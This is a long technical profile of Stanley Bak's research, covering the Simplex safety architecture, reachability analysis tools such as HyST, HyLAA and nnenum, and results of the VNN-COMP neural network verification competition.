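# Stanley Bak: from real-time systems at Illinois to verification research at Stony Brook

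## Education and doctoral work at Illinois, to 2013

Stanley Bak is a computer scientist at Stony Brook University in New York who builds methods and software for proving that control systems and neural networks behave safely. He finished a doctorate at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2013 and worked until 2018 as a research computer scientist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, in Rome, New York, and Dayton, Ohio. Before joining the Stony Brook faculty in autumn 2020, he also helped run Safe Sky Analytics, a research consultancy on verification and autonomous systems, and taught at Georgetown University. These dates come from *Stanley Bak*, a short biography from Stony Brook University.

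Most of Bak's work concerns cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines or processes run by software, such as an aircraft under automatic control. A bug in such software can cause a physical crash, and testing covers only the cases that somebody thought to try. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a stated property in every case the model allows. The proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model's equations describe it accurately.

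Many such proofs use the reachable set, which is all the states a system can get to from a given set of starting states. A state is a list of numbers describing the system at one instant, such as the position and speed of a car on a straight road. If the reachable set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. Exact reachable sets are rarely computable, so tools usually compute a somewhat larger set that contains the exact one. If this larger set has no unsafe states, the system is safe, but if it has some, the system may or may not be safe.

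### Degrees, fellowships and teachers

Bak graduated summa cum laude from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in 2007 with a bachelor's degree in computer science. He had won Rensselaer's Founders Award of Excellence for undergraduate research in 2004. He then earned a master's degree (2009) and a PhD (2013) in computer science at Illinois. Illinois awarded him its Debra and Ira Cohen Graduate Fellowship in 2008 and 2009, and a Science, Mathematics and Research for Transformation (SMART) scholarship supported him from 2009 to 2013.

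Marco Caccamo advised Bak's dissertation, *Verifiable COTS-based cyber-physical systems* (Bak, 2013), and chaired its committee, which also included Lui Sha, Sayan Mitra and James Hill. COTS stands for "commercial off-the-shelf". According to the *Stanley Bak* page on the bibliography site dblp, Caccamo co-authored all but one of Bak's systems papers up to 2013. The exception, a 2010 paper with Ashley Greer and Mitra, uses discrete abstractions to verify Simplex designs, which the next part explains. Two further papers from these years, with Joyce McLaughlin and Daniel Renzi, are pure numerical analysis.

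### The Simplex architecture

Proving an entire modern controller correct is often infeasible. Bak, Manamcheri and colleagues (2011) explain in *Sandboxing controllers for cyber-physical systems* that outside suppliers may write some of the software, the software may have no formal model, verification may cost too much, or the model may be too large to verify.

In the Simplex architecture, a simple trusted controller takes over when an unproven one is about to make the system unsafe. The idea is associated with Sha, whose 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes a switch between a high-assurance and a high-performance subsystem. Crenshaw's *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), an Illinois dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, starts from that paper. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) reports that engineers had used the architecture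 in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics.

The unproven controller normally drives the machine. It performs well but is usually too complex to verify. A much simpler, trusted controller is on standby. A decision module reads the machine's state at regular intervals and determines which controller's commands reach it.

The safety argument depends on the rule for switching controllers. A state is recoverable if no unsafe state is reachable from it under the trusted controller. At each check, the decision module works out every state the machine could enter before the next check, whatever commands the unproven controller issues. If all those states are recoverable, the unproven controller stays in control until the next check. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over at once, from a state that the previous check has already shown to be recoverable. A machine that starts in a recoverable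 state therefore never becomes unsafe. This guarantee doesn't depend on the unproven controller's code, so it holds even if engineers upgrade that code or an attacker infects it.

In this example with invented numbers, a vehicle travels at 20 m/s towards a wall 100 m away. It can brake at up to 5 m/s², the decision module checks every 0.1 s, and the unproven controller can accelerate at 2 m/s².

- Braking from 20 m/s takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m. With continuous checking, the trusted controller could wait until 60 m.
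- In one interval under full acceleration the vehicle covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m and reaches 20.2 m/s.
- Braking from 20.2 m/s takes 20.2² / 10 = 40.80 m.
- The vehicle therefore needs 2.01 + 40.80 = 42.81 m in hand, and the trusted controller must take over once position exceeds about 57.2 m.

Suppose the vehicle is at 57 m when a check runs. The unproven controller stays active, and at worst the vehicle is at 59.01 m and moving at 20.2 m/s by the next check. The brakes then stop it at 99.81 m. If the vehicle had been at 58 m at the first check, one more interval of acceleration would have put its stopping point beyond the wall. The threshold depends on speed, and at 10 m/s the same calculation puts it at 88.6 m.

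The guarantee depends on the physical model being right and the trusted controller behaving as the proof requires. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s², a vehicle that begins braking at 59.01 m needs 51 m and would stop at about 110 m, ten metres past the wall. An engineer could base the rule on 3 m/s² instead, but the takeover point at 20 m/s would then fall to about 30 m, and the high-performance controller would lose much of the road it could otherwise use. The trusted controller must also apply full braking when it takes over, and the decision module needs accurate readings of position and speed. Bak later returned to both parts of this problem, with reachable sets computed while the system runs (2014) and with Black-Box Simplex (2022), which does not need a trusted controller proved in advance.

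### System-Level Simplex

Early Simplex designs ran all three parts as application software. Even if engineers proved the trusted controller correct, the system could still fail, because an operating system that hangs stops every program running on it. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (2009), Bak, Chivukula, Caccamo, Sha and colleagues moved the trusted controller and the decision module from the main microprocessor to a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The unproven controller stayed on the microprocessor.

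Simplex in software protects against errors in a controller's logic or in the code that implements it. The separate FPGA hardware also protects against faults in the operating system, the middleware between it and the application, and the microprocessor. It does not protect against a failed sensor or motor, and an error in the FPGA's own logic would defeat it.

To test the design, Bak and colleagues injected faults into an inverted pendulum, a pole that topples unless a motor keeps correcting it. The design withstood faults in both the software controller and the operating system. They also designed a cardiac pacemaker this way and compared its safety guarantees with those of a previous-generation device. Tools automated part of the design process by building and checking a description of the architecture and generating the hardware code.

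Safety depends on a small piece of decision logic, which is the subject of Bak's master's thesis, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*. In an industrial case study, Bak (2009) used model checking, an automatic and exhaustive search of a model's behaviour, to help create and verify this logic. The result was verified code in VHDL, a language for describing hardware. The thesis lists the farm-machinery maker John Deere among its keywords. Sha and Caccamo's project on building safe systems from unverified components, listed on the research community site CPS-VO, was expected to transfer technology to the same company.

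Moving the trusted parts to their own chip also helped defend against attackers. The Stuxnet worm had by then reprogrammed industrial controllers so that motors ran outside their safe range while the operators' displays looked normal. Mohan and colleagues kept the FPGA arrangement and added the control code's running time as a trigger for the decision module. Control software of this kind is simple and repetitive, so its running time hardly varies, and injected code lengthens it. On a pendulum prototype, the system detected intrusions that changed execution time by as little as 0.6 microseconds. If an attacker escapes this detection, the ordinary Simplex switch still responds to the physical state. The scheme assumes regular tasks with predictable timing, infrequent updates and a trusted hardware component that only authorised engineers can access.

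### The dissertation: safety for a group of machines

In his dissertation, Bak names safety and cost as the two obstacles to using cyber-physical systems widely. He addresses safety at two levels. Simplex protects each machine from bugs in its own controller, and a command filter protects the group, assuming each machine follows the commands it receives.

Bak, Abdi and colleagues (2013) introduced the filter in *Using Run-Time Checking to Provide Safety and Progress for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*. A central coordinator sends orders over a network that may lose any message or delay it without limit. If a fleet of vehicles in formation is ordered to change route and one vehicle never receives the order, the others may drive into it. Acknowledgements do not help, since the network can lose those too. The filter sits between the coordinator and the network and blocks any order that could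 lead to an unsafe state under some pattern of delay and loss.

Abdi Taghi Abad (2014), in *Preserving Safety in Distributed Cyber Physical Systems with Unreliable Communication Channels*, a master's thesis by one of the co-authors, reprints the work with its central theorem. A safety property holds at all times on the unreliable network if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The property holds if no message ever arrives.
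2. After any message arrives, the property continues to hold if no further message ever arrives.

To prove this, suppose the system first becomes unsafe at some moment. If no message had arrived by then, the machines had behaved exactly as they would with a dead network, which contradicts the first condition. Otherwise, they had behaved since the latest message as if the network died just after it arrived, which contradicts the second. Conversely, an unreliable network can lose every message from some point on, so a design that fails either condition is unsafe. Engineers check the first condition at design time. The filter checks the second while the system runs, when it has to examine only one particular order rather than every order that anyone might send.

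The paper also deals with progress, since a filter that blocked everything would be safe. The coordinator breaks a large change of route into small steps. Each step is compatible with the one before, meaning that no collision can follow if some vehicles have moved to the new path and others have not. The coordinator sends the next step only when every vehicle has reported back. The filter takes the region between each vehicle's old and new paths and widens it by the vehicle's size. If two vehicles' regions overlap, the coordinator tries a smaller step. Arrival at the final route is guaranteed only if the network eventually delivers messages, a suitable chain of steps exists, and the vehicles' controllers converge on each target.

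Automated farm vehicles inspired the case study, and John Deere was among the funders. It ran in a simulator for small mobile robots, with vehicles of radius 165 units starting 500 units apart. In one experiment, a leader and two followers received a detour while the authors varied the share of packets the network lost. The first three columns below give the averages of five runs. The last column is a rough check. A message and its acknowledgement both get through with probability (1 − loss)², so dividing the loss-free time by that probability should predict the delay.

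| Packets lost | Time until all vehicles had the new route | Messages sent | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.85 s | 45.0 | – |
| 20% | 7.31 s | 57.6 | 7.58 s |
| 40% | 13.00 s | 94.2 | 13.47 s |
| 60% | 26.82 s | 176.8 | 30.31 s |

The fit is good, and it means the consequence of a bad network is delay. More distant detours also take longer and require more geometric overlap checks. Moving the detour point from 1,000 to 7,000 units along one axis raised the time from 1.94 to 9.83 seconds and the number of checks from 10,368 to 28,800.

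These runs measure the method's overhead. The safety claim rests on the theorem and on a model in which each vehicle moves exactly between its waypoints, so the proof does not cover a real tractor that slides out of the computed region. The run-time calculation can also become computationally demanding for more complicated machines. In *Safety and progress for distributed cyber-physical systems with unreliable communication* (2015), Bak, Huang and colleagues moved significant parts of it back to design time.

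### The dissertation: predictable timing on cheap hardware

All of this assumes that the computer responds on time. In a real-time system, a correct result that arrives too late counts as wrong. Bak's example in his dissertation is the F-16 fighter, which is aerodynamically unstable, so its control system must make adjustments dozens of times a second. Custom hardware can guarantee this timing but is exorbitantly expensive. Off-the-shelf hardware is cheap and much faster on average, but its designers paid little attention to worst-case timing.

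The dissertation focuses on contention for memory. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast store called the cache and fetches the rest from main memory. Network cards, disks and other processor cores use the same main memory, and when several try to use it at once, some must wait. With three active components, a task's worst-case computation time can nearly triple.

Bak's first attempt at the problem, a 2009 paper with Emiliano Betti, Rodolfo Pellizzoni, Caccamo and Sha, put a hardware buffer between each peripheral and the rest of the computer, so that a scheduler could choose when data moved. The processor's own memory accesses could still conflict with this traffic. *Predictable Execution Model* (Pellizzoni, Betti and colleagues, 2010), a report on which Bak is third author, extended the schedule to the processor. The model (PREM) divides a task into intervals with two phases.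 In the memory phase, the processor loads all the data and instructions the interval needs. In the execution phase, it computes from the cache alone, so peripherals can use main memory without delaying it. Each interval is padded to a fixed length, so its timing does not vary.

Pellizzoni and colleagues tested PREM on an ordinary Intel Q6700 processor, which they slowed to 1 GHz to resemble an embedded computer. One task took 0.5 ms with its data already in the cache and no peripheral active, and 2.9 ms with an empty cache and a peripheral transferring data. Under PREM it took a constant 1.6 ms, about the same as with an empty cache and no peripheral traffic, so PREM had removed the delay caused by contention but not the time needed to fill the cache.

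Other measurements were more mixed. An encryption program working on 128 kilobytes of data had 3,780 cache misses when compiled normally and 2 in its execution phase under PREM. On a synthetic task that read memory in random order, PREM was up to 28% faster than normal execution even without peripheral traffic, probably because it loaded the data in sequence. When the task read memory in order and there was no traffic, PREM was slower than normal execution, because a modern processor can do other work while it waits for data and PREM loses that advantage. PREM also requires the programmer to mark the intervals and declare the data they use.

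The 2010 experiments used a single core for real-time work. Bak and his co-authors studied multicore scheduling in two 2012 papers, and his dissertation covers interference from other cores as well as from peripherals. Research on PREM continued after the project. In *The Predictable Execution Model in Practice* (2021), Forsberg, Solieri and colleagues compiled real applications for PREM and reported a 16% performance loss on the PolyBench benchmarks.

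## Air Force research and tools for hybrid systems, 2013 to 2020

Bak worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory, first in the Information Directorate in Rome, New York, and later in the Aerospace Systems Directorate in Dayton, Ohio. According to a Stony Brook University profile, he was in the latter directorate's Verification and Validation group. By 2018 he listed Safe Sky Analytics as his affiliation on his papers, and he also taught at Georgetown. Much of his research in these years was on hybrid systems, and he wrote many of the papers with Taylor Johnson, Sergiy Bogomolov and Parasara Sridhar Duggirala.

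A hybrid system evolves continuously and also switches between discrete modes. In a heated room, for example, the temperature follows one differential equation while the heater is on and another while it is off, and a thermostat turns the heater on and off. Researchers usually describe such a system as a hybrid automaton, which consists of the modes, the differential equation for each mode, the conditions that allow a switch (guards) and the conditions that must hold while the system stays in a mode (invariants).

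### Real-time reachability

The decision module in a Simplex design must distinguish recoverable states from unrecoverable ones. Engineers usually identify the recoverable states in advance. In their slides *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014) explain why this is difficult. For a system with 11 variables, testing 100 values of each would require simulations from 10²² starting points. At one microsecond per simulation, this would take 317 million years, and the machine's real state could still fall between the points tested.

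A quicker method finds an ellipsoid of recoverable states. For a linear system, an optimiser can compute a trusted control law and a matrix P such that xᵀPx always decreases under that law, and the system is within its safety limits whenever xᵀPx is below 1. A machine that starts inside the ellipsoid xᵀPx < 1 therefore stays inside it under that law. The check is fast but too conservative, because an ellipsoid fits most recoverable regions badly. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has a volume of 2.55, while its enclosing box has a volume of 1,024. The method also excludes states in which the motor would reach its maximum output, and it needs a safety margin for whatever the unproven controller might do before the next check.

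In *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, presented in December 2014, Bak, Johnson, Caccamo and Sha (2015) let the machine leave the ellipsoid if a calculation during operation proves that it will return safely. The decision module computes which states the unproven controller's current command could lead to, then where the trusted controller would take the machine from there. It allows the command if the machine would return to the ellipsoid from every one of those states without breaking a limit.

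The calculation encloses the possible states in a box and moves the box's faces outward or inward over time. The engineer supplies a function that bounds how fast each variable can change anywhere in a given box. Take a single variable that obeys x' = x, starts between 1 and 2, and has a desired time step of 0.1. (These numbers are invented.)

- At the upper face, x changes at a rate of 2, so the face should move about 0.2, to 2.2.
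- Between 2 and 2.2 the rate can be as high as 2.2, so the face could reach 2.2 after only 0.2 / 2.2 = 0.0909.
- The algorithm therefore advances time by 0.0909 and puts the upper face at 2.2. The exact value is 2.1903, so the box is slightly too large, which is safe.
- With a desired step of 0.05, the upper face at the same moment is at 2.1955, and the excess falls from 0.0097 to 0.0051.

After each complete pass, the algorithm halves the step and starts again until its time runs out. It can give a rough answer quickly and a better one if more processor time is available. Errors build up over long periods because a box is a poor fit for a set that rotates or slants, but the switching decision only requires predicting the machine's motion until it re-enters the ellipsoid.

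The test system was an inverted pendulum with four variables and a motor of limited strength. The usable region was 227% larger than with the ellipsoid alone, and the best possible improvement, estimated from simulations, was 247%. The journal version, *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), describes the region as over twice as large, so 227% may mean 2.27 times the original size. For that version, Johnson, Bak, Caccamo and Sha also ran the algorithm on ARM processors and small AVR microcontrollers. This was the first demonstration of real-time reachability for hybrid systems on embedded hardware.

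Johnson and other co-authors later applied the idea to small autonomous cars. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the safety controller takes over when the car's reachable set touches an obstacle or an opponent's reachable set. *Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* (2023) also uses the algorithm and attributes the algorithm's portability to a standalone C implementation without recursion, dynamic data structures or elaborate libraries.

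### HyST: one model for several tools

By 2015 several tools could compute reachable sets for hybrid systems. They largely agreed on what a hybrid automaton meant, but each had its own modelling language and none could read a model written for another. Bak, Bogomolov and Johnson (2015) explain in *HYST* that this made it slow to try a model in several tools and hard to compare the tools' methods. It also limited the use of techniques that rewrite a model to make it easier to analyse, although many tools could have benefited from them.

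HyST translates models from the format of SpaceEx, a widely used tool, into those of Flow*, dReach and HyCreate, a tool that Bak had written. The translation has to account for small differences in meaning between the formats. For example, a switch between modes might set x to 0 and not mention y. SpaceEx then leaves y unchanged, but some other tools require an explicit line for this, so HyST adds it.

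HyST can also change a model's mathematics. One example is hybridisation, which Bak, Bogomolov, Johnson and two colleagues studied in 2016. This method divides the states into regions, replaces the nonlinear equations in each region with linear ones, and adds an uncertain term large enough to cover the difference. Tools for linear systems can then analyse the result, but the reachable set is larger.

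The project began in 2014, when Johnson was visiting faculty at the Air Force laboratory, according to the code repository, verivital's *HyST*. It built on a program by Christopher Dillo and Bogomolov that could read SpaceEx files. Bak added hypy, a library for running the tools from Python scripts. According to the repository, some tools fail to finish on some of its example models even after translation. Duggirala, Fan and colleagues (2016) taught HyST in a conference tutorial alongside C2E2, a verification tool that Duggirala had helped build.

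### HyLAA: every simulation at once

Engineers rely on numerical simulation because it is fast and handles many variables, but a single simulation covers only one starting state, and most systems have infinitely many. Bak and Duggirala (2017) introduced HyLAA, a tool that computes all the states that any simulation of a linear hybrid system could visit at its time steps. They call this "simulation-equivalent reachability".

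The method depends on the linearity of the differential equations, x' = Ax. After a fixed time t, the state is e^(At) times the starting state, and the matrix e^(At) is the same for every starting state. Doubling the starting state therefore doubles the result, and adding two starting states adds their results. Bak and Duggirala's *Direct Verification of Linear Systems with over 10000 Dimensions* gives the example of a point (1, 0) that moves to (a, b), so (2, 0) must move to (2a, 2b). For a system with n variables, n + 1 simulations are enough to calculate all others, even if the equations include a constant term.

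HyLAA stores the result as a star set, a set of states written as a centre plus weighted direction vectors, with linear limits on the weights. One simulation starts at the centre c, and one more starts at c + v for each direction vector v. At any later time, the first simulation gives the new centre, and subtracting it from each of the others gives the new direction vectors. The limits on the weights do not change while the system stays in one mode without reaching the edge of its invariant, so each choice of weights identifies one trajectory throughout.

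Bak and Duggirala use a harmonic oscillator as an example, with x' = y and y' = −x. Its states rotate clockwise around the origin, and the starting states have x between −6 and −5 and y between 0 and 1. As a star set, this box has its centre at (−5.5, 0.5), direction vectors (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), and weights α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1. Three simulations, from (−5.5, 0.5), (−5, 0.5) and (−5.5, 1), give the following star sets:

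| Time | Centre | First vector | Second vector | Range of x | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−5.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | −6 to −5 | 0 to 1 |
| π/2 | (0.5, 5.5) | (0, −0.5) | (0.5, 0) | 0 to 1 | 5 to 6 |
| π | (5.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0) | (0, −0.5) | 5 to 6 | −1 to 0 |

Suppose that any state with x at or above 5.5 is unsafe. At time π, x equals 5.5 − 0.5α₁, so HyLAA has to check whether any allowed weights make this at least 5.5. This is a linear program, a problem of satisfying linear inequalities or of finding the largest value of a linear expression under them, which standard software can solve quickly. Any α₁ between −1 and 0 meets the condition. Since x started at −5.5 + 0.5α₁, every start with x at or below −5.5 leads to an unsafe state. The solver might return α₁ = −1, which corresponds to starting at x = −6 and reaching x = 6. An engineer can run that simulation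 to see the failure.

Switching between modes complicates this. If part of a star set violates an invariant, HyLAA removes that part by adding another limit on the weights. With the invariant 0 ≤ y ≤ 5.1, the oscillator's last star set had 79 limits, which HyLAA cut to 25 by dropping those that newer ones made redundant. A guard that stays open for many time steps can also produce a new star set at each step, and the number of sets may grow exponentially over several switches. HyLAA merges them into a larger set, which may include states that no simulation reaches. When a merged set touches a guard, HyLAA searches for a real simulation that reaches the guard. If none exists, it splits the set and tries again.

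To test how HyLAA scales, Bak and Duggirala combined copies of a 28-variable helicopter model into one system. On a laptop processor, HyLAA handled 13 helicopters (365 variables, including time) in under a minute and 38 helicopters (1,065 variables) in under 20 minutes. It was generally faster than SpaceEx at its default settings, but the comparison is not exact because SpaceEx covers all moments in time and HyLAA covers only the time steps.

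That difference affects what a "safe" result means. With a time step of π/4, the oscillator's highest value of x at any step is 6, at time π, so HyLAA would report that the system is safe if the limit were 6.05. But the trajectory from (−6, 1) reaches x = √37, or about 6.08, at time 2.98, between two steps. A step of 0.1 would catch this violation, but could miss one if the limit were slightly closer to 6.083. Tools that cover all times enlarge each set by the furthest the system could move between steps.

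HyLAA also treats its arithmetic and its simulations as exact. Rounding errors are usually tiny, and Bak and Duggirala point out that engineers already trust ordinary simulations with the same errors. Still, if a system comes within rounding error of a limit, it might be on either side. C2E2 is designed to prove safety whatever simulation software the engineer uses, but in the worst case the number of simulations it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables.

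Later in 2017, Bak and Duggirala extended the method to systems with bounded outside inputs, such as disturbances and sensor errors (*Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*).

### A billion dimensions

When n is very large, even n + 1 simulations are too many to run, and their results take too much memory to store. For a system with a million variables, the matrix e^(At) contains 10¹² numbers and takes up about 8 terabytes. In *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (2018), Bak, Tran and Johnson avoid computing most of this matrix.

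Many problems have only a few independent uncertainties in the starting state, and their safety limits involve only a few quantities. With i uncertainties and o quantities, the linear program needs only an o × i matrix. This matrix can be computed with i simulations, one for each uncertainty, or with o simulations of a related system that uses the transpose of A. The program uses whichever method needs fewer simulations. *Numerical Verification of 10000-dimensional Linear Systems 10000x Faster* (Bak, 2018), an earlier step in this work, had already used small values of i and o to save time.

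Each simulation also has to be fast. The program starts from a vector v, computes v, Av, A²v and so on up to k vectors, and approximates the answer by a combination of them. This Krylov method replaces the exponential of a huge matrix with that of a k × k matrix. It works well if A is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. The program increases k until a bound on the error falls below one in a million.

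The billion-variable benchmark models heat spreading through a solid block. One small region starts at a temperature between 0.9 and 1.1 and the rest at 0, and the task is to find the highest temperature at the block's centre. Dividing the block into a grid gives one variable per grid point. The published version, Bak, Tran and Johnson (2019), gives these results:

| Points per side | Variables | Highest temperature | k | Run time |
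|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.02934 | 57 | 0.6 s |
| 100 | 1 million | 0.01005 | 544 | 18 s |
| 200 | 8 million | 0.00933 | 1,170 | 3 min 56 s |
| 500 | 125 million | 0.00890 | 2,764 | 1 h 46 min |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 0.00877 | 5,932 | 29 h 46 min |

Storing all 5,932 vectors for the largest case would have taken 46 terabytes. But the matrix is symmetric, so each new vector depends only on the previous two. The program extracts the temperature at the centre from each vector and discards the vector once it is no longer needed. The run fitted on a rented server with 160 gigabytes of memory.

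The coarsest grid gives a temperature more than three times too high. Most of the improvement comes from the first refinements, and going from 125 million variables to a billion changes the answer by only 1.5%.

This benchmark also suits the method unusually well because it has one uncertain quantity and one output, so the run amounts to a single very large simulation whose result scales with the starting temperature. The helicopter test is harder because it has many more uncertain quantities, though its safety limit still concerned a single average. With 2.7 million helicopters, the system had 76 million variables, nearly 22 million of them uncertain at the start, and the analysis took 79 minutes.

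Bak and colleagues write that their method exploits having few uncertainties in the starting state, few outputs and a sparse matrix, as well as symmetry in the matrix if it is present. The method needs more time and memory as a problem departs from these conditions. As with HyLAA, the results hold only at the time steps, and they depend on ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Keeping guaranteed bounds on every rounding error would have been infeasible for problems of this size.

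### The F-16 benchmark

These results depend on linear equations, which few aircraft fit. In their slides for *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, Bak and Duggirala name the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System as an inspiration for the work. The system takes control and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. In *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018), Bak and three Air Force researchers turned existing models of the aircraft into a public benchmark for verification tools.

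The F-16 model has only about 15 variables, but its equations are nonlinear, so a few simulations no longer determine all the others. Flow*, a leading tool for nonlinear systems, could handle around ten variables at the time. Parts of the model also come from look-up tables, which list values at particular points instead of giving a formula that a tool can analyse.

The automated manoeuvres add discrete switches. An outer controller moves between stages of a manoeuvre when continuous variables cross set thresholds, and it directs an inner controller that flies the aircraft. Two flights that start in nearly identical states can therefore switch stages at different times, and a tool has to follow both. Heidlauf and colleagues supplied pass-fail criteria based on the aircraft's flight limits and the range of conditions the model covers. They offered the benchmark as a starting point for analysing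 aerospace systems in detail.

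## Verifying neural networks and running VNN-COMP, 2019 to 2026

Star sets cannot exactly represent the nonlinear equations of the F-16, but many neural networks are nonlinear in a simpler way. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to each sum. This function is often the ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Weighted sums are linear, and a ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so Bak and his collaborators could extend star sets from linear systems to ReLU networks.

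Open-loop verification checks a network's output for given inputs, but not the behavior of any machine the network controls. Bak proposed one such test, which appears in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the report on a yearly competition he helps run. The test uses VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The task is to determine whether small changes to an image, affecting anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, can make the network misclassify it.

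ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system with experimental neural network versions, is a much smaller standard test. It has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, five inputs describing the aircraft and five outputs that determine which turn to advise. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each, for 186 problems in total. Early attempts took from seconds to days per problem, and some never finished.

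### Splitting ReLUs

A star set can describe all the values that one layer's outputs might take. The weighted sums in the next layer change its centre and direction vectors but not the limits on its weights. For each ReLU, a tool uses linear programs to find the smallest and largest input that the star set allows. If the input is never negative, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and if it is never positive, the output is zero. If the input could have either sign, the tool splits the star set in two. It limits the input to at least zero in one piece, and in the other it limits the input to at most zero and sets the output to zero.

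Both pieces are star sets, so the tool can continue to the next ReLU without approximation. But each undecided ReLU can double the number of pieces. If all 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network were undecided on every piece, there would be 2³⁰⁰ pieces, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Consider a tiny network that computes y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), with a and b both between 0 and 1. Each ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, so each output is at most 1. Bounding the two units separately therefore gives y ≤ 2. This is too high, because the two inputs are never positive together. Splitting on the sign of a − b gives a better answer:

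- If a ≥ b, then ReLU(a − b) outputs a − b. The input b − a is never positive on this piece, so the other unit outputs 0 without another split, and y = a − b ≤ 1.
- If a ≤ b, the roles are reversed, and y = b − a ≤ 1.

Splitting proves that y ≤ 1 using only two pieces, instead of the four that two undecided ReLUs could produce. It also finds real failures. If the property were y ≤ 0.9, the linear program for the first piece would return a = 1 and b = 0, and running the network on those inputs gives y = 1.

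### Path enumeration and nnenum

Each combination of signs for the ReLUs is a path through the network, and path enumeration follows the possible paths one by one. Bak, Hoang-Dung Tran, Kerianne Hobbs and Taylor Johnson published "Improved geometric path enumeration for verifying ReLU neural networks" in July 2020. Bak's tool nnenum, which he described in a 2021 paper, combines path enumeration with approximations to avoid following most of the paths.

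nnenum first tries to prove the property using a larger set that contains all the possible values and is quicker to compute. If that fails, it splits a ReLU and tries again on each piece, where the approximation is usually tighter. Kaulen and colleagues describe nnenum as using several levels of approximation while remaining complete, meaning that with enough time it can settle any problem of the kind it supports.

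One of these approximations is a zonotope, a star set whose weights are limited only by a fixed range for each. Finding its largest value takes a simple sum instead of a linear program. In the example above, a zonotope replaces ReLU(a − b) with (a − b)/2 plus an unknown amount between 0 and ½, and does the same for ReLU(b − a). The terms in a and b cancel, leaving y between 0 and 1, so the zonotope proves y ≤ 1 without any splitting. But when a = b, the true output is 0 and the zonotope still allows anything up to 1, so a property that depended on this case could force nnenum to split.

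Tran, Johnson and colleagues developed a related tool, NNV, which also uses star sets and can analyse control systems that contain networks. Bak co-authored the 2020 papers that introduced NNV and ImageStar, a form of star set for images. nnenum uses ImageStar to handle convolutional layers, which are common in image classifiers. In the competition, NNV first samples inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it applies successively tighter approximations and, where possible, an exact analysis.

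### How VNN-COMP works

The VNN-COMP website traces the competition to a 2019 workshop. The first edition was held in 2020. SAIL (2020), an Imperial College London group that entered two tools, reported that the organisers did not rank the entrants and mainly wanted to standardise and share benchmarks. Bak was first author of the report on the 2021 edition, with Changliu Liu and Johnson, and has co-written every annual report since. He and Johnson were general chairs in 2026.

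The organisers run all the tools on rented Amazon servers. Each team chooses among three types of server that cost about the same. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor (GPU), and the other two each have a GPU and fewer virtual processors. Networks come in a common file format called ONNX, and properties come in another called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes what a counterexample would look like, so a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description.

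A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores nothing. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, however many problems the benchmark contains. There has been no speed bonus since 2025. The main ranking, called the regular track, covers benchmarks that at least half of the entrants voted to include. An extended track covers the others.

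The rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) do not bar organisers from entering tools. Six of the report's nine authors were on teams that entered tools in 2026, including Bak and Johnson with two each. Some procedures limit the advantage this could give. The organisers publish the result files and scoring scripts, and in 2026 they also released the evaluation platform. In 2025, teams had to choose their tools' settings before the final test sets became public.

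Entrants have more influence over the choice of problems, because they propose many of the benchmarks and also vote on them. The team behind α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in 2025, proposed seven of that year's 25 benchmarks, one of them with outside collaborators. Bak and his group proposed three.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, so a perfect score was 1,600. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon on 24 July. The last two columns below are for 2026, and the count of wrong answers includes violations reported without a valid counterexample.

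| Tool | 2025 place (score) | 2026 place (score) | Problems solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 (1,566.9) | 1 (2,344.0) | 3,164 | 1 |
| vibecheck | – | 2 (2,278.6) | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 (1,228.4) | 3 (1,813.6) | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 (1,430.2) | 4 (1,725.5) | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 (796.4) | 5 (1,149.5) | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 4 (987.2) | 6 (1,055.5) | 1,776 | 1 |
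| Bright | – | 7 (1,000.5) | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | – | 8 (984.5) | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | 9 (665.3) | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | – | 10 (650.3) | 1,558 | 10 |
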